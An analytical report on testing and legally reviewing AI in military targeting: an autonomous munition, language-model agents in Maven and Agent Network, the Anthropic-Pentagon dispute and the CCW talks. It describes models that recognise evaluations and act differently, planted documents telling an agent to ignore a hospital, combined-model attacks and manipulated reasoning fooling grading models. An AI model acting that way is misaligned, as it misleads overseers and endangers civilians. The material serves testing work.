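The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged people in Gaza as suspected militants. Kane and Chaudhry summarise a +972 Magazine investigation, which reported that Lavender flagged some 37,000 people, that officers estimated its error rate at 10%, and that human reviewers spent about 20 seconds deciding whether to kill each person. The Israeli military disputes parts of that reporting, but Kane and Chaudhry don't specify which, so the figures are best treated as contested allegations.

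If the 10% figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one reviewer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At five minutes per name, the work would take about 3,100 hours, which 40 reviewers could finish in two weeks. On these figures, the technology didn't make 20-second reviews unavoidable, and they would have been a choice about staffing and speed.

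Still, the length of a review is only indirect evidence of its quality. Twenty seconds may be plenty to recognize a bus, but it is very little time to decide whether somebody belongs to an armed group, because the reviewer has to find and read records. Judging what the reviews achieved would require knowing how many of the wrong names the reviewers removed.

### A test with planted errors

Testers can run the munition's planted-error test in a simulator, with recorded pictures on the real display, so it uses no munitions. They need ordinary soldiers with the training the army will actually give, because the manufacturer's experts would make the display look better than it is. They should also check beforehand that the soldiers meet the required standard, or the test may be as uninformative as Patriot's.

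The test should match the tempo of a war. Soldiers should work at night, answer the radio and sit through long spells when nothing happens. If the army expects one operator to watch four munitions, one operator should watch four during the test.

The planted errors should cover different ways of going wrong:

- The display labels a combine harvester as a tank.
- The target is a tank, but a bus has stopped beside it.
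- The target is a tank, but a radio message has just reported friendly tanks in the box.
- The picture has frozen, and the display shows its age in a corner.
- Two munitions both label the same bulldozer as a tank.

A second group of soldiers should see the same scenes without the labels. Suppose 90% of them recognise the harvester, but only 70% of the operators do so when the display calls it a tank. The label accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points, which directly measures automation bias. If only 70% recognise it in both groups, the picture is probably too poor, and training operators not to trust the system too much won't help.

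Suppose 50 operators each watch 80 attacks, half of them in quiet conditions with one munition and half in busy conditions with four. Of each operator's 80 attacks, 4 are wrong. These invented results show what testers would record:

| Conditions | Errors stopped in time | Errors noticed too late | Errors missed | Correct attacks wrongly aborted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One munition, quiet | 85 of 100 | 8 | 7 | 38 of 1,900 (2%) |
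| Four munitions, busy | 55 of 100 | 22 | 23 | 152 of 1,900 (8%) |
| Both | 140 of 200 | 30 | 30 | 190 of 3,800 (5%) |

The average catch rate is 70%, but an army that plans to give each operator four munitions should use the 55% rate for that workload. That rate could easily be off by 10 percentage points in either direction. To show a catch rate above 95%, testers would need to plant 59 errors and have operators catch all of them, ideally with a different operator for each error.

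The last column matters because an operator could stop every error by aborting every attack. Suppose the munition makes 1,000 attacks, of which 10 are wrong. In busy conditions, the operators would stop 5 or 6 of the wrong ones, along with about 79 of the 990 correct ones. The army may well accept losing those correct attacks, but it should know about the loss before it uses the munition in combat. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force similarly stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, which in Hawley's view effectively took them out of the fight.

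Jamming lowers the benefit further. During the first five minutes, the munition may attack without the link. If the link is down during 40% of attacks, all in that period, the operators have a chance to stop only 6 of the 10 wrong attacks. At a catch rate of 55%, they stop about 3.

Testers should ask operators to give a reason for each abort, as Richard and colleagues recommend for rejected proposals in general. An operator who aborts an attack on a bus because the target looked too close to the edge of the box has made the right decision by luck and may not make it next time.

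One weakness of this design is that 5% of the attacks are wrong, compared with 1% in the munition's requirements. Operators who see an error every couple of hours will probably be more alert than operators who see one a week. At one attack every 6 minutes, each soldier spends 8 hours in the simulator. Planting 200 errors at the realistic rate of 1% would require 40 hours from each. Giving only a few soldiers the longer version would take less time and show whether they catch a smaller share of the errors.

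The test also leaves out some of what the Department of Defense wants to know about people and autonomous systems, such as how well they communicate. The department concedes that its measures for such teams are immature and that reaction time and accuracy may miss some of what matters. But those two measures cover most of what matters for an operator whose main power is to abort.

### Time to abort

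The 30 errors that operators noticed too late are partly a design problem. Suppose the display marks a target only when the munition starts its 15-second dive. The picture takes 1.5 seconds to reach the screen, and the abort signal takes half a second to get back. Under the munition's requirements, the signal must arrive at least 3 seconds before impact. The operator therefore has

$$15 - 1.5 - 0.5 - 3 = 10 \text{ seconds}$$

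to notice the alert, look at the picture, decide and press the button.

Now suppose that, of the 170 responses in which the operator noticed the error, half took 7 seconds or less, 18% took more than 10, and 5% took more than 13. Almost one response in five would come after the 10-second limit, which a designer could miss by looking only at the median, because it leaves 3 seconds to spare.

The remedy has fairly minor drawbacks. If the munition marks the target 3 seconds before it dives, the operator has 13 seconds, and 95% of those responses arrive in time. The munition flies about 125 metres further in those 3 seconds, and it may lose sight of a few tanks. But the overall catch rate would rise only from 70% to about 81%, because extra time doesn't help with the 30 errors that nobody noticed. Catching those would require a better display, better training or fewer munitions per operator.

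The number of munitions also affects the timing. If two start to dive at the same time, an operator who spends 7 of the original 10 seconds on the first has 3 left for the second. Staggering the dives would help, and so would requiring the second munition to wait until the operator has dealt with the first.

Some errors leave the operator too little time to react, whatever the display looks like. If a bus comes round a corner 8 seconds before impact, the operator has only 3 seconds to press the button once it appears on the screen, and hardly anyone is that fast. For such cases the army has to rely on the munition's own break-off rules and on limits on where troops may launch it.

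## Testing language models and AI agents used in targeting

Before anyone launches the munition, someone at a headquarters has to choose the box that it will search. They read drone reports, intercepted radio messages and maps to work out where the tanks probably are and who else is nearby. American headquarters now give some targeting work to language models, which are neural networks that companies train on huge amounts of text to write answers in ordinary sentences. The model may not control a weapon, but a badly chosen box can kill people even if every part of the munition works.

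A language model's answers are harder to grade than those of the munition's recognition model, which only chooses from a short list of labels. If an officer asks for a box, the language model might propose a good one but invent the reason for it, or give a sound reason but swap two digits of the grid reference. Testers have to decide which of these count as mistakes before they can measure an error rate. The army also buys the language model ready-made from a company that designed it for general use rather than for targeting, may not disclose the training data, and releases a new version every few months.

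Agents are even harder to test. Richard and colleagues describe an agent as a model together with its memory, its tools and a control program that calls the model repeatedly during a task. A plain model answers from the text the officer supplies, whereas an agent might search four databases, request a drone's latest pictures, hand part of the job to another agent and use the result a week later.

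Each of these steps can go wrong. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time. Real agents sometimes correct their errors and sometimes build on them, so the true figure could be well above or below 60%. Testers therefore need to measure whole tasks as well as single answers.

### Claude in the Iran campaign, and Agent Network

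The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, first used Anthropic's Claude models for military operations in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry report that in the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

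"Generate" could mean that Claude summarised targets analysts had already found or that it picked targets out of raw reports, and these tasks would need quite different tests. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct. There is no public count, though outsiders can't rule out a secret one. An error rate of 1% would mean 10 wrong targets on the first day, and 10% would mean 100.

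Kane and Chaudhry also caution against blaming AI for an American strike on an Iranian school that killed 156 people. The evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases. But an AI agent that searched the same databases could repeat the error faster, so testers should include out-of-date records in their tests.

The Department of War announced its next step, a network of AI agents, in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* (June 2026). Officials say the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. They promise "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but don't describe the tests. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a defence official outside the programme says that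 keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", but any system that sorts the options affects the choice. If agents find 200 possible targets and show the commander only 5, the commander never sees the other 195, so testers need to check a sample of those as well.

### What established tests take for granted

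Richard and colleagues provide the most thorough public analysis of the testing problem. They screened 26 documents, mainly on American, British and NATO practice, and listed 240 ways of testing AI or autonomous systems, from trials of single components to monitoring after deployment. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They examined what each practice assumes about the system being tested and identified eight assumptions, all of which they argue hold less well for AI agents.

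| Assumption | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes that testers can sample. | An agent makes up its actions as it goes. Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that screens the main attack both count as "reassign a unit", but only the second could lose the battle. |
| Testers know the inputs in advance. | The agent chooses its own sources, and may treat a sentence in a document it finds as an instruction. |
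| Links to other systems stay as they were in the test. | New databases, tools and agents can join later. |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process. | Each step feeds the next, so a small early difference can change the whole result. |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change. | The agent's memory changes its behaviour while the version number stays the same. |
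| The goal stays fixed. | The agent reorders its priorities. From outside, a sensible response to new intelligence can look just like a misreading of the commander's intent. |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave. | One agent's free text becomes another's input, and answers that are valid separately can clash. |
| An operator can follow what the system is doing and step in. | Agents are opaque, their behaviour shifts, and they can produce more than one person can watch. |

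Some of these assumptions were already unreliable for the munition, since an enemy can change what its cameras record. The changes in memory and goals are a bigger difference from the munition, whose recognition model stays the same until engineers retrain it.

Richard and colleagues deduced most of their argument from the properties of agents and the descriptions of test methods, and did not test any agents themselves. They also saw only public documents, so secret programmes may have closed some of the gaps. The study gives good reason to doubt that passing a test guarantees good behaviour in the field, but it can't show how often a particular agent will fail.

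### A planning agent and its three helpers

One of their five command scenarios shows how several of these assumptions can fail together. A planning agent receives a campaign objective and hands parts of the work to three subagents, one each for supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. The planning agent then combines their answers into options for the commander.

Richard and colleagues give no times or places, so imagine that the plan is for one launch of the munition:

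- The strike subagent proposes a box and a launch at 14:00, when the tanks usually stop there to refuel.
- The intelligence subagent sends a drone over the box at 13:00, the only hour when one is free.
- The supply subagent gets the munition to the launch site at 13:45.

Each answer is reasonable, and each subagent would pass if tested alone. But the operator's picture of the box is an hour old at launch and 80 minutes old by the end of the search. The munition's designers assumed that the picture would never be more than 20 minutes old.

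A single test of the whole assembly could also miss the problem, because two staffs that give the system the same objective may get different plans even if neither makes a mistake. In one run, the drone might pass over at 13:55, and the testers would see nothing wrong. The system also retains information from earlier planning sessions. If a staff rejected afternoon launches last week because of rain, the agent may keep avoiding them after the weather clears.

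Programmers could prevent this accident with a short rule outside the language model that rejects any plan whose last look at the box is more than, say, 5 minutes old at launch. The rule would work no matter how the agents had reached their plan, but it wouldn't help if they had chosen the wrong village.

### Narrower claims that tests can support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence can't support a broad claim such as "the planning system is reliable". They propose ten narrower claims that testers could support if the methods mature. The table gives examples of these claims for the planning agent.

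| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent has a defined job with defined limits. | Situations that testers draw from a written envelope, such as daylight launches over farmland |
| Testers can recognise a bad path as well as a bad answer. | A log of every source and tool, with a check of each step |
| Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions. | Attempts to get a plan with an old drone picture past the rule |
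| Testers can tell a real change from ordinary variation. | Many runs from the same starting point |
| They can find what caused the change. | Replays of a recorded run with one item of memory altered |
| Staff can correct or withdraw information in time. | A false report, a correction, and a search for plans that still use the report |
| The assembly performs as tests of its parts suggest, or testers can explain the difference. | The same situations with the agents arranged in different ways |
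| Testers can observe the messages between agents. | Garbled messages, and a record of how the next agent responds |
| They can trace a failure to its origin and see how far it spreads. | A known error in one subagent's answer |
| They can detect behaviour that appears only in the assembly. | Long monitored runs, and attacks on the whole assembly |

There is a strong case for testing the assembled system, because models that rarely produce unsafe output alone can do so much more often when combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which produced it less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the result doesn't predict how a headquarters system would behave.

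The assembled system is difficult to measure, though. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs. A programme office that compared two designs by running each once could easily buy the worse one.

Testers can save time by having another language model grade the results. This helps them choose which runs a person should read, but the grading model needs testing too. Researchers found that changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, could raise a grading model's false-positive rate by up to 90%. An enemy able to influence that reasoning could therefore change the grades.

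Many of the proposed methods exist only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. The ten claims also leave out the operator. Testers can study the operator by planting errors, as they would for the munition, but they first need to know how often the agents are wrong.

### New models within 30 days

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users "within 30 days of public release". This is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. The memorandum also lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and lets a new board waive requirements that are not in statute. (Kane and Chaudhry attribute a one-month requirement to NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June, as well, but the public text contains none.)

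Secretary of War Pete Hegseth argues in the January memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The argument has some merit, because if a new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, a six-month delay can lead to avoidable deaths. But finding out which model makes fewer mistakes requires testing both on the military task. The legal commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* objects that the memorandum turns oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate.

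Security approval for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry, because the process suits systems that rarely change. This delay has little to do with whether a model gives good answers. They propose granting provisional approval and monitoring the network continuously, while still requiring the model to pass a separate test of its abilities. Keeping that test separate seems right, since a secure model can still send a munition to the wrong place.

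The department relies on vendors' benchmarks for that test, which creates a conflict of interest, and even an honest benchmark may poorly predict how a model performs in targeting. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. They don't date the figures, and newer models may do better, but the range is still a reason not to use one general score to predict performance on another task.

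Lugo and Davis found that the department's main guidance on buying software gives weak or no direction on when to retrain a model, how to trace its versions, and what to do when its performance drifts. A programme office could therefore replace the model inside its planning agent and conclude that the old test report still applied.

### Memory that changes the system

An agent can also change without being updated. In another of the command scenarios, an agent keeps a picture of the sea around a group of warships and passes it from one watch to the next, mixing its own guesses with the observations. If it guesses on Monday that a boat without lights is hostile, a new officer on Thursday may see the boat labeled "hostile" with no sign that this was a guess.

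Wiping the memory before each watch would restore the tested system, but it would also remove the reason for having a memory. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the tested system and periodically giving it some of the inputs that the system in use receives. Suppose that two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 9 of 300 inputs. If the system in use later disagrees with the frozen copy on 27 of 300, its memory has probably changed its behaviour. An analyst then has to review those 27 cases, because some of the changes may be improvements.

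A false report may continue to affect an AI agent's proposals after an officer deletes it. A deleted report about a tank company, for example, may remain in a subagent's summary or in the reasons for the next day's plan. Testers can check for this by planting a false report, withdrawing it an hour later and seeing how long it affects the proposals.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. AI developers have reported that some of their models show signs of recognising evaluations. The same could easily happen in a headquarters exercise, because exercises often use invented country names and tidy reports, and lack irrelevant messages.

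Testers can measure the effect by running the same situations with and without such clues. If the agent proposes a dangerous box in 10 of 500 runs with an exercise heading and in 30 of 500 without it, an ordinary exercise with the heading would miss two-thirds of the errors. Some clues may remain after testers remove the ones they know about, so it helps to replay real messages from past operations and to compare error rates in tests with those in daily use.

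### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who sets the limits

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion. In February 2026 Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" instead, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

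The Pentagon's side has a reasonable point about reliability, because a commander can't plan on using a tool that may refuse the task. Thayer (2026), writing for an advocacy group in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. In NSPM-11 the White House went further, telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Testers would want the rule on changes anyway, since an unannounced change makes their results out of date.

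According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the ruling against it gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Kane and Chaudhry see problems in leaving such policy to private companies, but they add that the department's weak testing undermines its claim to be the sole judge of how to use the technology.

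At the appeal hearing, two judges treated the model's unpredictability as a reason for the Pentagon's concern. One called it "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If nobody can predict what a model will do, the government has reason to distrust it, but there is also a case for keeping it out of autonomous weapons. Both points also apply to rival language models.

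The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in California set aside a parallel designation and called the government's record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It did not rule on whether Claude is accurate enough for targeting. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged that the court would probably grant it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

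For testing, whether everyone knows a limit in advance matters more than who writes it. A ban on autonomous use works much like an operating envelope, and testers can plan for it. The company may know more about how the model fails, and the army knows more about where it will use the model, so each needs the other's information. Changing suppliers also creates testing work whichever side wins, because experience with Claude in Maven is weak evidence about any model that replaces Claude. In May the department raised the number of AI companies it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

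### A minimum test plan

Kane and Chaudhry want independent centres to compare AI with analysts on classified data, attack it with false inputs, and repeat the tests for each version. Together with the methods from Richard and colleagues, this gives a workable minimum for an agent that proposes boxes for the munition:

1. **Compare it with analysts.** Testers collect 300 past situations in which someone later established what was in the area. The agent and experienced analysts get the same sources, and other analysts mark the proposals without knowing which came from the agent. A bad box is one that contains no tanks, or contains a school, a camp or friendly troops. If the agent proposes no bad boxes, its rate is probably below 1% in situations like these.
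2. **Plant false data.** In another 100 situations, testers add a tank company that doesn't exist, a month-old picture with today's date, or a document that tells its reader to ignore a nearby hospital. They count how often the false item affects the proposal without a warning.
3. **Repeat the runs.** If a situation produces a bad box one time in 20, a single run will miss it 95% of the time, and testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. They could do this for the 20 most dangerous situations, a total of 1,180 runs. These still count as 20 situations, just as 50 passes over one tractor don't make 50 tractors.
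4. **Test every version again.** This includes new instructions, tools, data sources and subagents as well as new models. Suppose that a new model corrects 12 of the old one's errors but makes 9 new ones. The average improves, but an analyst should still read all 9, in case they involve hospitals.
5. **Set an expiry date.** The approval might lapse after 90 days, or sooner if the agent drifts too far from its frozen copy. A named officer then has to renew it on new evidence or switch the agent off.

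Marking would take about 106 hours, or roughly a week for three analysts, at 10 minutes for each of the first 400 proposals and 2 minutes for each repeated run. That fits within the 30 days, but only if the situations, the correct answers and the analysts are ready before the company releases the model. The work also needs an independent team, and Kane and Chaudhry report that the department's test offices had been cut and that there was no sign by August of the testing sandbox Congress had authorised.

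## Legal review during design

A legal review is a state's check on whether it can use a new weapon lawfully. A munition can meet every requirement in its contract and still be unlawful to use. The army writes those requirements and can relax them, but it has no such power over the law of war, which comes from treaties and the settled practice of states.

Legal reviewers need much of the evidence that testers collect, which is most useful while the design can still change. A lawyer who first sees a munition after its trials can only approve it, reject it or add restrictions to the manual. At the concept stage, the lawyer could ask for a lens good enough to distinguish an ambulance from a troop carrier.

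### Article 36

The main rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state to determine, during the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Because the list includes study and acquisition, the duty starts before a prototype exists and also applies to a country that buys a finished weapon abroad.

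Few weapons are unlawful everywhere. The munition is more likely to be lawful over farmland and unlawful over a town, so a useful review will usually set conditions on its use. Reviewers generally judge a weapon by its expected use, since almost any weapon can be misused. The munition's operating envelope describes that use, so a vague envelope would leave the lawyers with little to judge.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, China and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not. The protocol doesn't prescribe a procedure for reviews or appoint anyone to inspect them, and states rarely publish them. In a September transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate said that some states that have joined the protocol have no review procedure, while some that haven't joined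 have effective ones.

The United States conducts legal reviews of its weapons as a matter of policy. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) traces the practice to 1974 and the current requirement to the Pentagon's Directive 5000.01. The U.S. Department of Defense told a Stockholm research institute that an authorised attorney must check each planned purchase against domestic law, arms control obligations and the law of war. The policy sets no single procedure, so the Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own regulations. The senior review of autonomous weapons is in addition to this legal review (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

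A policy is easier to change than a treaty, but even if the department dropped its reviews, the law of war would still limit how American forces could use the munition. Some lawyers also argue that the duty to review has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines that question for weapons that use AI.

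### What the lawyers need from the testers

A lawyer reviewing a rifle can concentrate on the rifle, because a soldier will decide whom to shoot. The munition chooses which vehicle to attack, so the lawyer also has to consider whether its design and the rules for launching it let commanders obey the law during an attack. Three legal rules matter most.

**Distinction** requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. It also protects medical vehicles and soldiers who have surrendered. The main evidence is the rate at which the recognition model mistakes other vehicles for tanks, and the lawyer needs separate rates for ambulances and for each condition in the envelope. The model's average rate met the limit, but the model makes far more mistakes in woodland, so a lawyer who saw only the average might approve launches there.

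The law doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so a lawyer can't look up whether the army's limit of 1% wrong nominations is low enough. A comparison with the artillery or guided missiles the army already uses would help, but the lawyer would still have to make a judgement.

Surrender is harder to recognise because, at 25 centimetres per pixel, a person seen from above is about 2 pixels wide. The model could not detect that a tank's crew had climbed out with their hands up, or even that anyone was there. The image becomes more detailed during the dive. At a steady speed, the munition has covered four-fifths of the distance by the abort deadline, 3 seconds before impact, and the same person is then about 10 pixels wide.

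Engineers could therefore have the munition check for people late in its dive, and testers could try this with dummies beside a tank. But enemy soldiers also stand beside tanks. If the munition aborted its attack whenever it detected a person, the enemy could protect each tank by posting a sentry beside it.

**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Testers can help estimate the harm. If fragments can kill within 40 metres, each explosion covers about 5,000 square metres. If 500 civilians were outdoors and spread evenly over the box's 25 square kilometres, an average of 0.1 would be within range. But people gather along roads, which tanks also use. If civilians were ten times as dense there, the average would be one person per attack on a road.

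No test can measure the military advantage of an attack. Destroying a tank that is about to break through a defensive line gives a greater advantage than destroying one that is waiting for a new engine, and the law sets no ratio of tanks destroyed to civilians killed. Commanders have to weigh military advantage against civilian harm for each attack, using what they know at the time.

This weighing is harder with the munition, because the commander has to decide before anyone knows which tank it will hit, or where. A cautious commander could consider the worst attack that the box allows, such as one on a broken-down tank beside a crowded bus stop. If that attack would be excessive, the commander should redraw the box or choose another weapon. Lawyers can make this procedure a condition of approval, but they can't do the weighing years in advance.

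**Precautions in attack** include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancelling an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Much of the evidence on these precautions comes from the operator trials. Operators caught far fewer wrong attacks when watching four munitions than when watching one, so a lawyer could reasonably ask why the army can't give each munition its own operator.

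When a jammer cuts the abort link, operators cannot cancel an attack. Tests can show how often the link fails and how many mistaken attacks go ahead as a result. Lawyers who accept these figures could still disagree about whether the army has done all that is feasible or should have chosen a weapon that stops when it loses contact.

### A review in stages

Backstrom and Henderson (2013), in *New capabilities in warfare*, argue that developers should know the legal principles that apply to using a weapon. Lawyers should know how troops will use it and help write workable guidelines for them. For the munition, lawyers and developers could work together in four stages.

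| Stage | What the lawyers have | What they might decide |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The target list, the box and the time limit | A preliminary opinion that attacks on tanks in open farmland could be lawful |
| Design | Draft requirements, hazard records and drawings | Conditions, such as a limit on mistakes with ambulances and a check for people during the dive |
| Testing | Error rates for each condition, abort times and operator trials | Approval for farmland, but no launches into woodland |
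| After retraining | Results for the old and new models on the same pictures | Confirmation of the approval, or a new review |

The preliminary opinion relies on promises because there is nothing to test yet. By the time test results arrive, the army may have spent hundreds of millions, and officials may treat the opinion as an approval. It would help if the lawyers listed the facts they relied on, such as the size of the warhead and the number of buildings in the box, and said that the opinion would lapse if any of them changed.

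Legal conditions also work better as testable limits in the contract than in a legal memo. For example, the duty to protect medical vehicles becomes the separate error limit for tracked ambulances.

Frequent retraining makes legal review difficult. If engineers retrain the model every month and a full review takes three months, three newer versions will exist by the time the lawyers finish. The army could agree in advance which changes need a full review. These might include a new type of target, a new camera, a move to a different region, or a result above the error limit in any listed condition. For other updates, a lawyer would check the comparison with the old model, which might take a day.

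### Advisers inside the companies

Wood and Hamilton think legal reviews usually come too late for software that learns. If a review begins when a system is ready to deploy, officials are far behind the technology, and any defect they find forces the company to redo every version built on the flawed one.

The two authors propose that the United States and other NATO militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review happens during development instead of at the end. Each company would decide when to consult the advisers, who would add no oversight of their own. The same arrangement would serve testing, the legal review and the senior review, which all draw on the same evidence. The proposal doesn't remove rules, because cutting bureaucracy can't make a learned model easier to test, and many rules that look unnecessary were responses to past accidents,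 some of them deadly.

For the munition, an adviser might notice in the second month, long before the flight trials, that the training pictures include no tracked ambulances.

Voluntary advice is more attractive to companies, but a company with a serious problem may be the least willing to ask about it. An adviser who has spent two years helping to fix a design is also poorly placed to judge it, so it seems sensible to have a lawyer from outside the company sign the final review, with access to the adviser's notes. This would use up some of the time that the advisers save. Advisers also would not shorten the trials, because 59 launches without a failure would take just as long.

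### The case against relying on review

Some critics think that no review could make certain autonomous weapons acceptable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on those that target people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapon would have to recognise civilians and also spare soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals, a spread that one army's legal review cannot prevent. It renews its call for a ban in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a 3 December post on its law blog.

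The ICRC wants to limit weapons that target objects to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can stop being lawful targets, as when a bus that carries soldiers in the morning carries schoolchildren in the afternoon. The hypothetical munition would probably satisfy both of the ICRC's proposals even though it could kill the crews of its targets, because the proposals depend on what a weapon is meant to target rather than on who is killed.

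Human Rights Watch also wants to prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. That would cover the munition unless a person's choice of the box, the time limit and the type of target counts as meaningful control. In its 2023 analysis of Directive 3000.09, the organisation objects that the directive doesn't absolutely prohibit any autonomous weapon, and doesn't say what an "appropriate" level of human judgement is or who decides. It adds that promising "sufficient confidence" in a weapon is weaker than the older wording, which was to "ensure" that the weapon was robust.

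Part of this dispute is about evidence. If a future model could reliably recognise surrender, the ICRC's argument about wounded and surrendering soldiers would be much weaker. But test results can't resolve whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. An Article 36 review can't resolve that either, because lawyers must apply the law as it stands. Anyone who thinks the law is too permissive has to get it changed, and most efforts to do so have gone through the United Nations.

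### The text of 4 September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. On 4 September a group of government experts adopted a report with "a set of elements of an instrument", or material for a possible agreement whose legal force is undecided. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the report had taken 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

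The report covers any combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by an operator. The munition meets this definition. In a statement that the United Nations transcribed on the day of adoption, the chair said that a system counts if it chooses targets from within a class. A system used against a particular formation that the attack's planners have chosen is different. This distinction is close to the American one between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

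It is less clear which components the definition covers. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted text only requires them to operate together. Sensors and analysis software might then need their own Article 36 review just because they could feed data to an autonomous weapon. For example, lawyers might have to review the AI agent that proposes boxes for the munition, and that review would close a gap in American testing policy.

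**Testing.** In den Bosch said the adopted risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The July draft gives an idea of what this could involve. According to the ICRC's summary, it called for tests in realistic and variable environments, and for identification, selection and engagement functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. During the final week, Australia, Mexico and Ukraine argued for realistic simulations, while the United Kingdom wanted simulations only "when necessary". Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, so the July draft is a better guide to what states discussed than to what they accepted.

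The chair also listed a requirement for control and human judgement, with details of how people exercise them. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, had proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also proposed requiring a way to deactivate the weapon in time or have it destroy or disable itself, and barring the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement. The munition's box, clock, abort link and disposal field are attempts to provide the same safeguards. By July, the negotiators had dropped the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature.

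*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in January some participants objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews and testing. By the last day, the paragraph on reviews used the word "must". But the chair had reworded it to allow for differing national obligations, and Turkey put on record that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations. A state outside Additional Protocol I can therefore accept the text without taking on a new duty.

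The experts also discussed when a modified weapon needs a review. The December draft asked for one when a change had a "significant impact" on how the weapon finds and engages targets. The United Kingdom preferred "material", which it called more familiar to legal reviewers, and the chair adopted that term throughout the text, according to a United Nations transcript of 3 September. An engineer could not tell from either term whether a given round of retraining requires a review.

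The same revision removed a paragraph telling states not to make, buy or transfer autonomous weapons that they couldn't use lawfully. The removal matters for early design because a ban on use takes effect only once somebody wants to use the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still describes the adopted text as a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

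### The November conference

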